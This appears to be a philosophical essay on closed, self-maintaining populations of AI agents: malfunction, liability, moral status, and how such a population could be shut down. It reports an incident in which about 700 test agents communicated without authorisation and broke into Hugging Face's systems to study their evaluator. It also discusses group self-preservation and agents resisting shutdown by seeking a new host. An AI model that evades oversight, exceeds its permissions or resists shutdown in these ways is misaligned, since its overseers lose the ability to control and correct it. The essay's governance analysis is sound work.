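Suppose the invented population of tool writers, testers, record keepers and earners existed, and each kind of agent had a different owner. The population would be closed, but nothing in it would adjust its exchange with the outside world on behalf of the whole, and it would have no procedure for making decisions. Its closure would still affect what counts as a fault in a member, who answers for harm the population does, whether the population deserves moral consideration and how anyone could stop it.

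### Faulty by one standard

On the organisational account, the testers' function is to block faulty updates to the tool writers' software, because this helps maintain the closed set that maintains the testers.

Suppose two faulty updates arrive each week, and the tool writers can repair the damage from one a week. Full tests catch 90% of faulty updates, so on average only 0.2 a week get through. Then the testers' owner rents out more of their time to other customers and tells them to run quick checks instead, which catch 25%. On average, 1.5 faulty updates now get through each week, so the backlog grows by 0.5 a week and reaches ten unrepaired faults after 20 weeks. Eventually the tool writers can no longer repair the earners' software, and the income that paid for all the agents stops.

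The testers did what their owner wanted, but by the population's standard they malfunctioned. Testers that ignored the order and kept running full tests would perform their function in the population while disobeying their owner. Meeting the population's standard isn't necessarily better than obeying the owner. If the earners made their money by fraud, for example, defrauding people would be part of their function.

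The best objection comes from the rival view that functions depend on selection. Basl argues in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that an artefact's parts have functions because of the process by which someone designed or selected them. If gears thrown over someone's shoulder happened to land in the form of a clock, the result wouldn't have the purpose of telling the time. On this view, the testers' function depends on what their designers and owner chose them for. If nobody designed the population as a whole, the testers have no further function in it and haven't malfunctioned.

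*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) makes a more general objection similar to Corti's: closure can't specify norms at all. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, is more sympathetic to the organisational account but argues that living systems also serve ends outside themselves, as partners in a symbiosis do. By analogy, an AI agent could have one function for its owner and another in the population.

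These objections count against the word "malfunction" more than against the prediction. Even if Basl is right, the quick checks will eventually stop the earners, and the owner could not predict this from their own standard. An engineer who uses the word should therefore say whose standard the agent fails to meet.

### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose the collapse costs an outside customer $60,000. The population can't answer for the loss, because it has no intentions and nothing in it could consider a complaint and respond on behalf of the whole. Proponents of ecosystem-level closure treat ecosystems the same way. They distinguish moral agents, who can make moral judgements and bear responsibility, from moral patients, which moral agents ought to take into account, and they hold that an ecosystem can at most be a moral patient.

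Responsibility therefore stays with the people and organisations that own, operate or design the agents, or with a member that can itself bear responsibility, such as a person who belongs to the closed set. But it may be hard to establish which of them is liable. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes three obstacles:

- When a failure spreads through a network of well-behaved agents, it may have no proximate cause, meaning a cause linked closely enough to the harm for the law to assign liability.
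- When agents come to collude without instructions to do so, there may be no intent to attribute to anyone.
- When every component works as specified, a claim based on a defective product may fail.

The first and third could both apply to the customer's loss. The testers followed a lawful order, and the harm came months later through two other kinds of agents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two legal questions. The first is who, if anyone, is liable for what a single agent does. Liability often requires a failure to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user could have expected the harm, perhaps neither is liable. The second is how to divide responsibility among several agents. Existing law offers joint and several liability, which would let the customer claim the full $60,000 from any one of the liable owners, who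 could then seek contributions from the others. But this helps only after a court has decided which owners are liable.

Ethicists call the difficulty of finding one responsible person in a large organisation the "problem of many hands". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this idea to systems of many AI agents, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that responsibility becomes diffuse among owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behaviour. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no single end.

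In a closed population, the chain of causes behind a failure can run in a circle. The earners failed because the tool writers did, the tool writers failed because the testers let faults through, and the testers depend on the earners' income. But closure suggests where to look for a responsible party, because the loop relies on boundary conditions, and people control many of them. Someone supplies the model weights, someone rents out the computers, and someone gave the testers their order.

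Recent proposals mostly involve recording these connections before anything goes wrong. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses two approaches.

| Approach | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An identified person or organisation answers for everything the agent does | The law rarely holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee or control |
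| Legal personhood | Others can sue the agent itself, and a court can seize its assets | The agent needs assets in its own name and under its control |

The difficulty with registration grows as instructions become more general. An owner who tells an agent to make a million dollars has little idea what it will do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes also registering the documents that define an agent's authority, which might make it easier to see when the agent exceeded it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) claims only that infrastructure of this sort makes the question of who is liable tractable, not that it settles it.

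*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) also bases accountability on identifiable human or organisational operators, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. It does so because agents are easy to copy, replace or reconfigure, so a penalty or a bad reputation may not stay attached to them.

Törnberg begins with an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out about the system that was evaluating them. Because the agents were all in one company's tests, it was at least clear which organisation had to explain what happened, whereas if they had belonged to four separate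 owners, each owner could have blamed the other three.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) challenges the assumption that only a true agent can be accountable. It argues that the pressing question is whether it is useful to treat an AI as if it had goals, not whether it has them. The question matters most when an agent with no identifiable owner causes harm. By the same reasoning, a court could treat a closed population as a legal person without deciding whether it is an agent.

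This could work for compensation. If the population had a $9,000 reserve, a court could seize it, though the customer would still be $51,000 short. It wouldn't be a good deterrent, because the population as a whole couldn't foresee a penalty and change course to avoid it. A threat would have to influence the owners or the individual agents, and the owners might even be less careful if a legal person took the blame.

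### A good of its own

Biocentrists are philosophers who hold that every living thing has a good of its own, so that weedkiller, for example, is bad for a weed whether or not anyone minds. Their position needs a feature that all living things have and that nothing else has. Holm (2017), in *Teleology and biocentrism*, examines whether the organisational account can supply it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

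1. A system that maintains itself through closure has an end of its own, which is to continue existing.
2. Whatever has an end of its own has a good of its own, because events can help or hinder it.
3. So whatever is closed has a good of its own.

A biocentrist adds that anything with a good of its own deserves direct moral consideration, meaning it matters for its own sake and not just because it is useful. The argument is attractive partly because researchers could test for closure without first agreeing on what life is. But Holm notes that candle flames and hurricanes might have a rudimentary kind of closure, and concludes that the account points towards "teleocentrism", the view that anything with an end of its own, alive or not, can matter morally.

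Proponents of ecosystem-level closure welcome this result because it allows an ecosystem to have a good of its own. They use it to support ecocentrism, which values ecosystems for their own sake, and to redefine sustainability as a duty to help such systems persist. Many biocentrists reject this step because they think an ecosystem only seems to have a goal, as a by-product of organisms pursuing their own ends.

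The proponents acknowledge that a society that practises slavery might be closed, in which case their argument would seem to give it a good of its own that others should promote. They reply that the people in it also have a good of their own, so the well-being of the whole must include that of its parts. They suggest that conflicts between the good of the whole and the good of its parts generally involve some malfunction, but leave the problem for later work.

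The suggestion about malfunction is unconvincing. If forced labour keeps the society going, then by the standard of persistence it is working properly. The proponents have a better reply, since they also insist that facts about how a system is organised don't settle what anyone ought to value. We can use the theory to identify what would keep the slave society going, but we need a separate moral theory to judge whether it should continue.

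Holt finds a value judgement even earlier in the argument. Holt argues that the organisational account the philosopher Peter McLaughlin published in 2001 treats persistence as the only good of a biological system, and that this is a value judgement rather than a finding. If the same is true of later versions, step 1 already assumes some of what step 3 is meant to prove.

Applied to AI, the argument would imply that any closed population of agents has a good of its own, even one that lives by fraud. The same would be true of the two software bugs that protect each other from detection, so an engineer who fixed either bug would be acting against something that matters for its own sake. A further problem is that any combination of separate closed populations would also meet the two basic conditions and so have an additional good of its own. A stricter test of closure could exclude these combinations,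 but the pair of bugs would still pass it.

Mossio and Bich doubted that closure would occur outside biology. Their doubt is a prediction about what exists, so it would not be a reason to reject the result if a population of AI agents passed the test for closure.

Basl draws a different lesson in reply to an earlier paper by Holm. If self-maintenance gives living things interests, it would be arbitrary to deny that it gives other things interests too. Basl accepts that artefacts have interests but says these come from selection, including selection by a designer, and allows that there may be good reasons to discount them. On this view, each tester might have interests because somebody designed it, while a population that came together by accident would have none, like the accidental clock. On Holm's argument, the population has a good of its own however it arose.

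A defender of Holm's argument can reply that direct moral consideration may carry very little weight, so almost any human interest could outweigh a population's good. Shutting the population down might not harm it much if someone kept a copy that could be restarted. Whether individual AI agents can suffer is a separate question. Basl points out that a being with a psychology would have psychological interests whatever its origin, and those interests wouldn't depend on closure.

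### Changing the population

An owner can give a single agent new instructions or switch it off. A closed population that isn't an agent can't receive instructions as a whole, and stopping one member may have almost no effect. If 40 testers share the work equally and someone stops one, the other 39 can cover its share by each doing less than 3% more.

Stopping a different member could stop the whole population. Suppose three clusters, each of ten agents, maintain themselves except that all three rely on one further agent to pay for their computation. Most of the 31 agents are replaceable, but stopping the one that pays would stop the other 30. It has much the same position as a connector in a pollination network. Someone who wants to shut down the population should look for such a member, and someone who wants to keep it running should make sure there is a substitute for that member.

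Finding that member requires a map of what depends on what. Hammond and colleagues recommend documenting these dependencies and cite Bommasani and colleagues' 2023 proposal for "ecosystem graphs", which record how datasets, models and their uses rely on one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest watching the graph of interactions between agents for stable groups that exchange a lot of information. They worry that such a group might develop abilities that none of its members has. But this graph could miss the agent that matters most, because an agent that renews an access key every 90 days may hardly appear in it, and two agents can exchange thousands of messages without maintaining each other.

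Tomašev and colleagues compare the task to governing a system rather than aligning a single agent with human values. They propose four layers of defence:

- market rules that shape how agents deal with one another, including keeping their market separate from the open internet and critical infrastructure;
- basic safety requirements for each agent;
- monitoring and oversight;
- regulation.

*Institutional AI* (2026) likewise treats the whole system of interacting agents as the thing to align, through roles, incentives and accountability. A second 2026 paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, applies this approach to collusion between AI agents that act as competing firms. Public rules state the penalties in advance and monitoring detects violations, so complying becomes the best strategy even for an agent that doesn't care about the rules. This enforcement changes what the members do without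 requiring the population as a whole to understand anything.

Another way to intervene is to change the boundary conditions. If the data centre stops serving the invented population, all the agents stop at once, however well they maintain one another. This could harm outside customers who rely on the earners, and it could fail if the agents have copies elsewhere. A temporary halt does less damage. Hammond and colleagues mention the circuit breakers that suspend trading on financial markets when prices move too sharply. A pause is probably safer for software than for an ecosystem, since idle agents barely deteriorate. For the same reason, a closed population could resume after a pause, so a pause alone won't end it.

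Aligning individual agents may not be enough, even if they all run on one model. Retraining that model would change every member at once, but Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out. Good individual behaviour also wouldn't have prevented the invented population's collapse, because the testers collectively caused it by doing as they were told.

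The assumption that the population isn't an agent could also be wrong. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents may come to rely on one another so much that self-preservation becomes a goal of the group, even if no member has that goal. They use "goal" loosely, so a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict what it does. By that standard, a population whose tool writers always repair damaged testers might already seem to have the goal of preserving itself.

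One could test whether a closed population is also an agent by exposing it to a threat that no existing repair role covers, such as notice that the data centre will close in a month. If every agent keeps doing its usual work until the computers stop, the mutual repair was only upkeep, and cutting off supplies should be enough to shut the population down. If the agents divide up the work of finding a new host, they are acting much more like a group agent, and whoever intervenes should expect resistance.

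In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no clear case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The agents in the July 2026 incident came closer, since Törnberg reports that they developed shared objectives beyond their assigned tasks by communicating with one another. But Törnberg does not suggest that they kept one another running. Blocking their communication channel might have stopped them, but it would do little to a closed population whose members maintain one another without exchanging messages.
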